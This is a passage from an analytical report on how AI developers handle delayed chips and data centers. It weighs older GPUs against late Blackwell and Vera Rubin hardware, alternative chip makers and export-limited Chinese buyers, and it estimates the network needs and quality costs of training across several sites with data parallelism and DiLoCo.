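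The next reported problem was in the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips together with their cables and cooling. According to Bajwa's January 2025 Reuters article, *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports*, the first Blackwell racks were overheating and had faults in the connections between chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks and had since cut some of those orders. Some customers were waiting for a later version of the rack or planned to buy older chips. Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at one of its Phoenix sites, but when delays appeared, OpenAI asked it for older Hopper chips instead.

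Nvidia has confirmed much less than The Information reported. It acknowledged a production problem that required a new mask and gave a shipping date late in its financial year. It did not confirm a three-month delay, and Huang had already denied earlier reports that the 72-chip server overheated in testing. When Reuters asked about the January report, Nvidia and Amazon declined to comment, and Microsoft, Google and Meta did not reply before publication. The Phoenix story therefore depends entirely on The Information's unnamed sources. Bajwa doesn't say how many Hopper chips OpenAI wanted or whether Microsoft supplied them, so the report is better evidence that OpenAI considered the swap than that it made one.

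### Hopper sales during the gap

Nvidia's results show that customers could buy Hoppers while they waited for Blackwell. Hopper sales drove revenue in the quarter to July 2024, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said Hopper supply had improved and shipments would increase over the following two quarters. In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia's data center revenue was about $31 billion, almost all of it earned before Blackwell shipped in volume. Nvidia reported $11 billion in Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025, well above the forecast of "several billion".

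Hopper sales had almost ended by the following autumn. Nvidia (2025) reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025. Hopper contributed only about $2 billion of it, according to a summary of the earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. At $25,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips for all of Nvidia's customers. Low demand was probably not the reason, because cloud companies had sold out of GPU capacity that autumn and the Hoppers already in use were fully occupied. Developers had roughly a year to buy new Hoppers in large numbers.

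Demand for AI chips of all kinds was rising, so the sales figures can't show how many customers bought Hoppers in place of late Blackwells. But they suggest that Microsoft could have met OpenAI's request. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other company. In December 2024, a month before the Phoenix report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of power but no longer short of chips.

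### How many Hoppers replace 50,000 Blackwells

Fully replacing the 50,000 Blackwell GPUs in Phoenix would have required about 126,000 H100s, based on Nvidia's published specifications. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB200 rack at about 2,500 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, so one Blackwell GPU is as fast as 2.53 H100s. The count is the same for the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but may achieve somewhat higher utilization because it has more and faster memory. The ratio also holds in 8-bit training. A developer who had planned to use Blackwell's 4-bit format would have needed more of the older chips, because they have no hardware for it.

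The power and space comparison assumes that a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, which is Nvidia's maximum, and that a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts. It also assumes four H100 servers per rack, as in Nvidia's reference design. The power figures exclude cooling and other building loads. The cost comparison again uses Epoch AI's estimate that the GB200 offers 1.9 times the performance per dollar.

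| | Planned Blackwells | Hoppers for equal speed | Hoppers for equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 50,000 | 126,000 | 65,000 |
| Training speed | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Power | 83 MW | 161 MW | 83 MW |
| Racks | 695 | 3,950 | 2,040 |
| Relative cost of chips | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

A company of Microsoft's size could have afforded the swap. Google's reported order works out to about $25,000 per GB200 chip, probably more, so 50,000 would have cost at least about $1.25 billion, and enough Hoppers to match them about $2.4 billion. These numbers are rough because manufacturers rarely publish prices. Epoch AI takes the speeds in its database of more than 180 accelerators from datasheets, but fills in some release prices from news coverage and price archives. The developer would also still own the Hoppers when the Blackwells arrived, and could use them for other work.

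Space is a more serious problem. The H100 racks hold fewer than half as many GPUs as the GB200 racks, and each GPU is slower, so matching the GB200 racks' training speed takes nearly six times as many racks. If the hall in Phoenix had room for only the planned 695 racks, standard H100 racks would have provided 18% of that speed. Denser liquid-cooled racks with 64 Hopper GPUs each would have provided 35%. A developer with a hall designed for the new racks can therefore run out of floor space before power, although an older building with widely spaced racks may have room to spare.

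Using Hoppers also requires a larger network. Each GPU in these systems usually has its own connection to the cluster network, so 126,000 Hoppers need two and a half times as many connections as 50,000 Blackwells. A standard three-layer network of 64-port switches can link at most 65,536 GPUs at full speed, which is enough for the planned Blackwells. The full set of Hoppers would need a fourth layer, larger switches, or slower links between parts of the cluster. A GB200 rack joins 72 GPUs through Nvidia's much faster internal links, while an H100 server joins only eight, so with Hoppers more of the synchronization traffic (the updates that keep copies of the model the same) has to use the slower cluster network.

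A larger cluster also has more failures. If the Hopper cluster lost a fifth of its time to failures, as in Meta's test with 98,000 GPUs, and the smaller Blackwell cluster lost a tenth, the developer would need 142,000 Hoppers to match it. But reports about the Blackwell racks suggest that new chips have early faults, so either cluster could lose more time.

### With the site's power fixed

The extra 78 megawatts for the larger Hopper cluster would cost about $48 million a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is little compared with the price of the chips. The problem is getting a connection for it, because a data center has a fixed power supply and a developer can't usually double it within a few months. Spreading the chips over several sites would help, but the developer would then have to train across the distance between them.

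If Phoenix had only enough power for 50,000 Blackwells, Microsoft could have run about 65,000 Hoppers there. These would have provided 52% of the planned training speed, a loss of 4.9 months of trend growth. Replacing each Blackwell with a single Hopper would have provided 40%, a loss of 6.9 months. Buying extra chips would therefore have recovered only 2.0 of the 6.9 months with power fixed, but all 6.9 with ample power and space.

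The result depends on how much power the new racks actually use. If a GB200 rack draws 132 kilowatts instead of 120, the developer has more power to reuse and can reach 57% of the planned speed, which reduces the loss to 4.2 months. Nvidia advertises much larger efficiency gains for Blackwell, including ten times the previous generation's output per megawatt, but that figure comes from a test of running finished models and doesn't apply to training speed.

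If the delay is long enough, installing older chips immediately gives a developer more compute by its deadline than waiting. Suppose the deadline is six months away and Hoppers are available now. At 52% of the planned Blackwells' speed, they do as much work by the deadline as the Blackwells would in 3.1 months, so waiting gives more compute only if the Blackwells arrive less than 2.9 months late. The reported delay of "three months or more" was close to this break-even point. With nine months until the deadline, the break-even delay is 4.3 months, the same as for a developer with a fixed budget. A developer can also start on Hoppers and replace them when the Blackwells arrive, but it then has to buy both sets of chips and loses training time during the exchange.

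### Why older chips run out

The break-even delay of 4.3 months applies only if the Hoppers are available immediately. If they take time to arrive, the new chips have to be delayed longer than that for buying Hoppers to be worthwhile.

| Wait for the older chips | Delay at which they provide more compute, with nine months to the deadline |
|---|---|
| None | More than 4.3 months |
| 3 months | More than 5.9 months |
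| 6 months | More than 7.4 months |
| 9 months | No advantage |

Older chips can cover a short delay if the developer already has them in stock or on order. If the developer orders them only after learning of the delay, they may arrive too late to help, because chips take months to manufacture. Extra Hoppers that went into production in August 2024, for example, might have arrived at about the same time as the delayed Blackwells.

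The manufacturer also has little reason to keep making the old generation. It can usually earn more from the new one, and both need many of the same suppliers. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and both require advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SMM, a Chinese market-data company, reported in September 2026 that chipmakers were prioritizing Blackwell products, which reduced the supply of new H200s.

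How much this matters depends on the cause of the delay. If a design fault holds up the new chip, the packaging and memory intended for it may be free for other products. The Information reported that TSMC would have to leave some production lines idle until Nvidia had fixed Blackwell. But if the new chip is late because memory or packaging is scarce, the manufacturer can't easily make more of the old one either. Each extra Hopper then uses memory or packaging that could have gone into a faster chip.

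An individual developer can sometimes get around a shortage of older chips by paying more than its competitors, but that only moves existing chips from one buyer to another. If Blackwell is late for every developer and they all need extra Hoppers, total Hopper production limits how many they can get. One company can therefore cover more of a delay with older chips than the whole industry can.

### Vera Rubin in 2026

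Nvidia's next transition, from Blackwell Ultra to Vera Rubin, tests whether buyers could make the same substitution two years later. Blackwell Ultra is an improved version of Blackwell, sold as the B300 or, when combined with Nvidia's own processor, as the GB300. Vera Rubin combines the Rubin GPU with a processor called Vera. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, Kress said in February 2026 that Nvidia had sent customers the first samples and that production shipments would begin in the second half of the year.

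Doubts about that schedule had appeared by the summer. *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported that in June, companies that build Nvidia's servers dismissed the doubts and expected business to pick up from the third quarter. *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that at an event in Tokyo on 15 July, Huang called claims of a delay from manufacturing problems "not true". In its August results, Nvidia (2026) said that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production" and that racks were running at five cloud companies, including Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

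Nvidia's working Vera Rubin racks don't show how many it can make. In November, the Taiwanese outlet udn's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* cited industry sources who said that a shortage of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, had delayed large-scale production from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. The GB300 was still the main product. Foxconn and Quanta, which assemble the servers, would suffer little because they already had experience delivering existing systems in large numbers.

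A few days later, Nvidia published its results for the quarter to 25 October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts Vera Rubin revenue at nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, out of $107.6 billion for data centers. This is hard to reconcile with a general delay, since Nvidia had already shipped many Rubin systems when the report appeared. But Vera Rubin made up only 19% of data center sales, so the claim that the GB300 remained the main product is plausible. Blackwell had reached about 31% in its first quarter of volume sales, when the total was much smaller. The memory shortage may have slowed the growth of Rubin production without stopping it.

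Nvidia also expects customers to get the new systems running sooner. It says the largest cloud companies needed about one month to put Vera Rubin into use, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. If that holds for other customers, a developer could receive its systems a few weeks late and still stay on schedule.

### Lower specifications and a late rack

A manufacturer short of the right memory can avoid a delay by delivering a slower product than planned. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, Nvidia lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second in early September 2026. It also cut the speed of the links between GPUs from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. Nvidia gave no explanation, but TechRadar suspects that the company chose reliable deliveries over the higher target, partly because memory makers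 had reportedly struggled to reach it, though in February Samsung had begun shipping memory that exceeded Nvidia's stated speed requirement.

For training, the reduction is fairly small. The rating of the eight-GPU Rubin server fell from 140 to 130 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) in 8-bit training and from 280 to 270 in 4-bit training. These cuts equal one to two and a half weeks of trend growth. Slower links could also reduce utilization, but even a run limited entirely by them would lose only 1.4 months. The server's memory bandwidth also fell by 26%, which matters more for running models than for training them.

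Replacing missing Rubins would be much harder. Nvidia rates an eight-GPU B300 server at about 36 petaflops in 8-bit training, so it would take 3.6 of them to match one Rubin server at the lowered rating. In 4-bit training, it would take about 2.5. Replacing each Rubin server with a single B300 server would therefore lose 9.6 months in 8-bit training and 6.8 months in 4-bit, so a developer has to know which format it will use before it can work out how many older chips it needs.

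The older chips were also hard to get. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, citing Taiwan's China Times, reports waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of B300s and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300s. These figures again come from unnamed people in the supply chain, but Kress also said in November that demand still exceeded supply. A developer who ordered GB300s in mid-November after reading that Vera Rubin was late would have received them between late February and mid-May 2027, in the same half-year that the delayed Rubins were due. B300s ordered then might not have arrived until August.

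Existing orders were reportedly arriving as normal, so a developer who had ordered GB300s earlier was in a better position than one ordering late. Nvidia was still increasing sales of the older generation, Blackwell Ultra, while it introduced Vera Rubin. But customers had already claimed most of the production capacity, and late orders could not increase it.

Limited memory supply may keep chips scarce for several years. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. The company expects to use $203 billion of this in its next financial year. The memory contracts make it more likely that Nvidia can build its planned chips, but they may leave less memory for competitors and don't guarantee extra chips of an older generation.

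The delay reported for Nvidia's Kyber rack would affect developers differently. Kyber is supposed to combine 144 Rubin Ultra chips, the successors to Rubin, into one unit. In July 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped from 2027 to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Swings In Premarket* attributes the delay to a large circuit board that was hard to manufacture, and adds that Nvidia had also cancelled an alternative design with two 72-chip racks back to back.

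Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports that Nvidia called its roadmap "intact" ten days later. Huang promised large deliveries of Vera Rubin but didn't address the Kyber report. If SemiAnalysis is right, customers could still put Rubin Ultra chips into the existing rack design, called Oberon, so a developer could avoid buying older chips. Each chip would be just as fast, but fewer of them would be connected to each other by fast links. How much this slows training depends on how often GPUs in different racks have to exchange data.

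### Chips from another maker

Another company's chips may be available when Nvidia's are late. Google designs TPUs, Amazon designs Trainium, and AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's. A developer that already uses several types can order next from whichever company delivers first. Anthropic, which had trained on Google and Amazon chips, agreed in November 2025 to use Nvidia systems for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of capacity. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a delay prompted the deal, but the deal shows that a leading developer can work with three chip designs.

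The main drawback of switching to another chip is the software work. Most of the arithmetic runs in code that developers tune to a particular chip and often write in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. To use another chip, they have to rewrite or replace that code, change how they divide the model among chips, and check that training still behaves the same way. If utilization falls from 40% to 30% in the meantime, the developer loses 2.1 months of trend growth, in addition to the engineers' time. A team that starts this work only when its Nvidia order is late may finish after the order arrives.

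AMD's MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4, compared with Rubin's usual eight, so each stack can run more slowly. TechRadar calculates that the MI455X can reach 23.3 terabytes per second, more than the lowered figure for Rubin, with memory running slightly below the industry-standard speed. This protects AMD if memory makers can't produce enough very fast stacks. But if stacks of every speed are scarce, a chip that needs 12 is harder to supply than one that needs eight.

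### Chinese developers

American export controls prevent Chinese developers from freely buying the newest Nvidia chips, so they rely on older or weaker chips long term. Omdia estimates that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024. Many were probably H20s, a version Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak training speed, so 230,000 H20s would match only about 34,000 H100s by that measure. A developer that makes up the difference by buying more chips also needs several times as much space and power.

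Even that supply later shrank. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and in its 2026 forecasts it assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China. Chinese buyers turned to resellers for the older but faster H200. SMM found that the price of a complete H200 system rose from 2.1–2.2 million yuan in late 2025 to at least 5.7 million in mid-September 2026. Used systems were only 6.3% cheaper than new ones, and some offers sold out within hours.

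At that price, matching 50,000 Blackwells would cost about 90 billion yuan, assuming eight GPUs per system. It would also take 15,800 systems, more than the market could have supplied. The largest batch SMM recorded had 256 systems, or about 2,000 GPUs. SMM's prices come from conversations with traders, who may gain from making supply look scarce, but even if its figures were far off, resellers would still have far fewer GPUs than a frontier training run needs.

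## Training one model across several data centers

If a new data center is late, a developer may still find enough power and floor space for its chips by spreading them across several other buildings. It can then train one model in all of these buildings at once, using chips that would otherwise sit in a warehouse. This can make up for a late data center but not for late chips, because the developer still has the same number of chips.

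The benefit of training across several data centers depends on how much unused power the developer has elsewhere, at its own sites or at rented ones. Suppose a late site was meant to hold half of a run's chips, and the run would fall 5.2 months behind the trend without them. If other sites have room for all of those chips, and training across the distance is 5% slower, the run falls only 0.4 months behind. If they have room for half of those chips, it falls 2.5 months behind.

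### Splitting each batch between sites

The usual method is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model and works on different training data. The copies are identical at the start of each training step. The developer divides the next batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing speed, so that they finish at about the same time. Each site runs its part of the batch through the model and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The sites then exchange their gradients and combine them into a weighted average. Each site uses this average to update its copy, which makes the copies identical again for the next step.

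Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one data center had processed the whole batch. Data parallelism across sites therefore slows training but doesn't make the model worse. Developers can also split a model by giving different chips different layers, or parts of the same layer. Those chips have to exchange data many times within a single step, so developers usually split models this way only inside one building, where connections are fastest.

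The sites have to synchronize once per step, so the length of a step determines how fast the connection between them has to be. For a run of length L on D tokens, with B tokens in each batch,

time per step = L × B / D

A bigger batch means fewer, longer steps, which leaves more time for each exchange. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the best direction for changing the model, and more text makes the estimate more accurate. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, however, extra text hardly improves the estimate, so the model needs more tokens in total to reach the same quality, and the developer wastes compute.

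The critical batch size seems to grow with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. A run with four times as many tokens can use batches twice as large, but it also needs twice as many steps. If the run takes the same number of days, each step has to take half as long. Larger models also produce more gradient data, so as runs grow, the sites have to exchange more data in less time. Extending the run helps because each step can take proportionally longer.

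### A ten-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, examines data parallelism for a training run far larger than any so far. Epoch AI chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that stand idle much of the time, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. In its design, a developer builds a data center next to each plant and links the data centers in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber. The data centers together have 10 gigawatts of power, enough for about 51,000 of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks.

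At 30% utilization, these racks could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, roughly 100 times the training compute of Grok 4. Epoch's hypothetical example is a model with 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model would use only 4 trillion of its parameters for each token, which limits the computation needed, but the sites would still have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion.

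For a dataset of that size, Epoch extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from work by Bergsma and colleagues. The run then needs 1.8 million steps, so each can take 4.8 seconds. Epoch wants synchronization to add at most 5%, or five days, to the training time, so it allows up to 250 milliseconds of synchronization per step.

Most of this time is spent sending the data. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and each link has to carry about that much in both directions. This takes about 190 milliseconds with links of 6 petabits per second. A signal also needs 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, because light in a fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer. The equipment at each site adds very little, so the total is just under 220 milliseconds.

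A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it would be cheap compared with the data centers. Epoch estimates that the link would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the racks another $150 billion.

Epoch's estimate of the network's cost is probably too low, because it leaves out the optical transceivers at both ends of each link. At 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) per channel, as Epoch assumes, the ring would need about 345,000 transceivers. If each cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion. That is more than eight times Epoch's total but only about 4% of the construction cost, so the network would still be affordable.

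The critical batch size is a more serious uncertainty, since nobody has trained on anything close to 2,000 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the critical batch size were half of Epoch's estimate, each step would take 2.4 seconds and synchronization would add 9% instead of 5%. The delay could also be smaller than Epoch calculates, because Epoch assumes that the chips sit idle while the sites synchronize. In practice, a site can start sending the gradient for the model's last layers while it is still calculating the rest.

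The power supply is less certain than the network. Epoch uses these plants only to show that the region has enough capacity, and doesn't expect these particular ones to be available. All 23 together have 10.03 gigawatts of spare capacity, so the design has almost no reserve to cover the loss of one.

### Two campuses and a present-day model

A developer with one late site would more likely need to connect two campuses than 23. The budget below assumes two campuses connected by 300 km of fiber and a 90-day run with DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens. Llama 4 Behemoth is a reasonable stand-in for the model being trained, since it was the largest whose training details Epoch knew. It has 2 trillion parameters, uses 288 billion of them per token, and trained on at least 30 trillion tokens.

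The run has about 476,000 steps of 16 seconds each. Accepting a 5% slowdown allows 0.8 seconds per step for synchronization, of which the signal's round trip takes 3 milliseconds. Sending the 32-terabit gradient in the remaining time requires a link between the campuses of about 40 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction. With the equipment in Epoch's design, one pair of fibers carries 51 Tbps. Laying 300 km of new fiber would cost about $16 million at Epoch's price per kilometer.

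This model used about a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. If the parameters and tokens both grew by the same factor until the run matched Grok 4's compute, and the batch size grew with the square root of the tokens, the link would need about 220 Tbps, or five fiber pairs. That is still 27 times less than a link in the ten-gigawatt design. In either case, the distance hardly matters, because a round trip at 3,000 km would take only 30 milliseconds.

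However, the campuses need a dedicated connection. Over a 400 Gbps link, each exchange for the 2-trillion-parameter model would take 80 seconds, five times as long as the calculation between exchanges, and the 90-day run would take a year and a half. A developer that can't get a faster link has to send less data.

### Synchronizing every few hundred steps

Sites can send less data by training separately for a while before comparing results. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) introduced the best-known version of this method for language models, *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication").

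All the sites start with the same parameters, θ_old. Each then trains its own copy for many steps on its own data, using an ordinary training method (the inner steps), and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_site. The sites calculate how far each copy has moved and average the results:

Δ = average of (θ_old − θ_site) over all sites

They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it for one larger update, the outer step. In its simplest form, this is

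θ_new = θ_old − η × Δ

where η sets the size of the update. If η is 1, the new model is simply the average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous outer updates into the next one and gave better results than plain averaging. Every site then replaces its copy with θ_new and starts the next round.

In the main experiment, eight workers each trained a copy of a 150-million-parameter model and synchronized every 500 steps. The finished model had a perplexity of 15.02, where lower perplexity means better text prediction. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of compute and data reached 15.30, so DiLoCo did slightly better with 500 times less communication. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, and in most of the tests the workers started from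 a model already trained for 24,000 steps in the usual way.

This first version reduced the total amount of data but not the peak rate, because the sites still sent the whole model at once and waited for it to arrive. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. The sites send the model in parts at different times, continue training while a part is on its way, and use only 4 bits for each number they send. In a test with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens, the method matched data parallelism's loss, another measure of prediction error, while sending 400 times fewer bits. The researchers estimate that the run would take about 9 hours over a 1 Gbps connection, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism.

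The same techniques would greatly reduce the link that the two campuses need.

| How the two campuses synchronize | Data per exchange | Link needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per parameter | 32 terabits | 40 Tbps |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits, pausing for up to 5% of the time | 32 terabits | 400 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits, in parts while training continues | 8 terabits | 5 Gbps |

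In the last row, the link is in constant use. If the campuses divide the model into 20 parts, each part takes about five training steps to arrive, so each campus applies the combined update with a delay. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

### What is lost in quality

Unlike data parallelism that synchronizes at every step, DiLoCo changes the result of training, because the weights of the model's copies diverge between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training models of different sizes with one, two, four or eight copies that synchronized every 30 steps. They tuned the settings for each combination of model size and number of copies, and compared the loss with that of ordinary data parallelism.

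| Model size (parameters) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The loss increases with the number of model copies and decreases with model size. The researchers predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would do better than data parallelism above a few billion parameters, and their runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed this.

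Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Between the 1.3- and 2.4-billion-parameter models with ordinary training, compute rose 3.4-fold while loss fell by 5.4%. At that rate, the 1.1% loss penalty for eight copies is equivalent to dividing compute by about 1.3, or losing 1.7 months of trend growth. The penalty for four copies is equivalent to losing less than half a month.

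Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a larger penalty from the same data. It finds that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, or losing 3.0 months. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's baseline, DiLoCo with one copy, which did slightly better than ordinary training because the outer step seems to help even when there is nothing to synchronize. The smaller penalty is more relevant for a developer choosing between DiLoCo and data parallelism. By either estimate, a developer with a slow connection does better to join two or three large sites than eight small ones.

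### Sites that don't wait for each other

In both earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site had to take part in each exchange, so one slow or broken site delayed all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. A central program collects part of the model from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and sends back the combined update. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out can copy the current model from another site when it returns.

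This flexibility is useful when a late data center opens in the middle of a run. In one test, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips for half of the work and eight groups for the other half. Training took 75% of the time it would have taken with four groups throughout, the best possible result. With data parallelism, it took 102%, because copying the model to the new groups and exchanging gradients with them took more time than the extra chips saved.

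The new method also makes it easier for sites with different chip generations to work together. The researchers combined two types of Google TPU, whose speeds differed by up to 18%, and added further random differences. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. The new method raised this to 100%, and the model's scores were about the same. The method still waits briefly for other groups, and without that wait the average score on image tasks fell from about 37 to 26.

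The simulations of hardware failures are less relevant to present-day clusters. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88% of the time. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary on Google DeepMind's website, compares this with 27% for data parallelism, but the 27% is for a system that stops completely after every failure. A system that continues with its remaining chips reached 58%. The simulation also assumes that each chip fails about once a year, while Llama 3's training had one interruption for every 5.8 years of GPU time. At the Llama 3 rate, the simulation's results for 150,000 chips would apply to about 870,000 chips, and the advantage would shrink to 98% compared with 88%.

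The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of only 2–5 Gbps. Training was about as fast as in a single data center and more than 20 times faster than with data parallelism over the same connections. But the researchers call the comparison with data parallelism "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large run with that method would reserve much more bandwidth.

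The results for model quality are good but not uniform. With eight groups and models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, average scores were within one point of data parallelism on text tasks and one to two points lower on image tasks. The gap closed with more training data, and the two methods were level for the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. After post-training, that model scored higher than its data-parallel counterpart in mathematics but lower on a test of general knowledge. According to the paper, Acker and colleagues found their own version of DiLoCo worse than data parallelism, so the details of the method probably matter.

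The largest of these comparisons used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, around 17,000 times less than Grok 4. The trend with model size is encouraging, but a developer relying on it for a frontier run would be extrapolating a long way. Data parallelism that synchronizes at every step avoids that risk, but it requires enough fiber between the data centers.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Pre-training across sites is hard because every copy of the model has to incorporate what the others learn. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating and scoring attempts at tasks, which doesn't change the model. A distant site can do this work with its own copy of the model and send back the text and scores, without calculating gradients.

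Sending text takes very little bandwidth. Suppose a round of training uses 100,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. At 4 bytes per token, that comes to 64 gigabits, which a 400 Gbps link carries in a fraction of a second. Sending an updated model with 2 trillion parameters back to the distant site takes 80 seconds, but the site can keep using the old version until the new one arrives.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the model trains on attempts at tasks made by an earlier version of itself, typically two to five updates old. The main campus can therefore train on one set of attempts while other sites produce the next. Generating attempts is easy to move to other sites, and it takes more chip time than training on them because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

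INTELLECT-2, a model from the company Prime Intellect, is the largest example Epoch AI found of reinforcement learning spread over the internet. More than 800 machines contributed attempts at tasks, which were used to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, so there is little public evidence about training bigger models this way.

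A developer with a late site could therefore divide the work by type. Its best-connected campus can handle pre-training and the model updates in reinforcement learning, while smaller or more distant sites generate the model's attempts at tasks. The larger the share of the run that is reinforcement learning, the more of the late site's work these other sites can do. They can't help while the developer is still pre-training.

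### Known runs on more than one site

Leading developers already train across more than one building, but they have published few details. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 in several data center buildings close to each other. Epoch guesses that there were two to four buildings, possibly all on one campus, with a combined power of around 40 megawatts. A run like this avoids the limits of a single building, but it may still depend on one local power supply.

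When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pre-trained the model in multiple data centers simultaneously. This is better evidence that a frontier developer will accept the extra complexity when it wants more compute than one cluster can provide. But we can't tell how close the run came to Epoch's design without knowing the distances between the data centers and the speed of their connections.

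In May 2025, Nvidia tested a much longer connection by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch describes the method as similar to Google's. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's gradient is about 5.4 terabits, a sixth of the amount in the two-campus example. The test supports Epoch's claim that distance isn't the main obstacle, though a test can be much shorter than a full training run.

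Microsoft has gone furthest in planning for distributed training. It wants to connect its large data centers in a network that would allow "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse" regions of Azure, its cloud business. The Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart, are among the largest of these, and Microsoft plans several gigawatts for the Wisconsin site alone.

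Epoch estimates that Fairwater Atlanta could train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, assuming 30% utilization. In 90 days, the site could perform 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by itself, almost five times the training compute of Grok 4. Microsoft and its customers therefore need to connect sites only for runs well beyond Grok 4's scale, or when part of a site is late.

Companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research train models over the ordinary internet, using whatever machines people contribute. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained with DiLoCo. The machines trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then synchronized for 7 minutes. At the end of 2025, the largest completed runs of this kind had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Epoch thought frontier companies were unlikely to adopt the approach because they could afford more efficient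 data centers.

### Why the network has to exist first

A developer that learns of a delay a few months before a run usually can't build a network in time. The 300 km of fiber costs only $16 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on chips, but the route may cross several states and need permits from many authorities, which Epoch expects to be complex to arrange. The developer could instead rent unused fiber already in the ground. That may be realistic for the single pair in the two-campus example, but it is much less realistic for the 120 pairs in the ten-gigawatt design.

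Having a second building ready is an even greater obstacle. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch, so a developer has to start on a replacement site long before it knows that the first will be late. Smaller sites may get power sooner. Epoch cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year. Even with power available, the developer still has to build the data centers.

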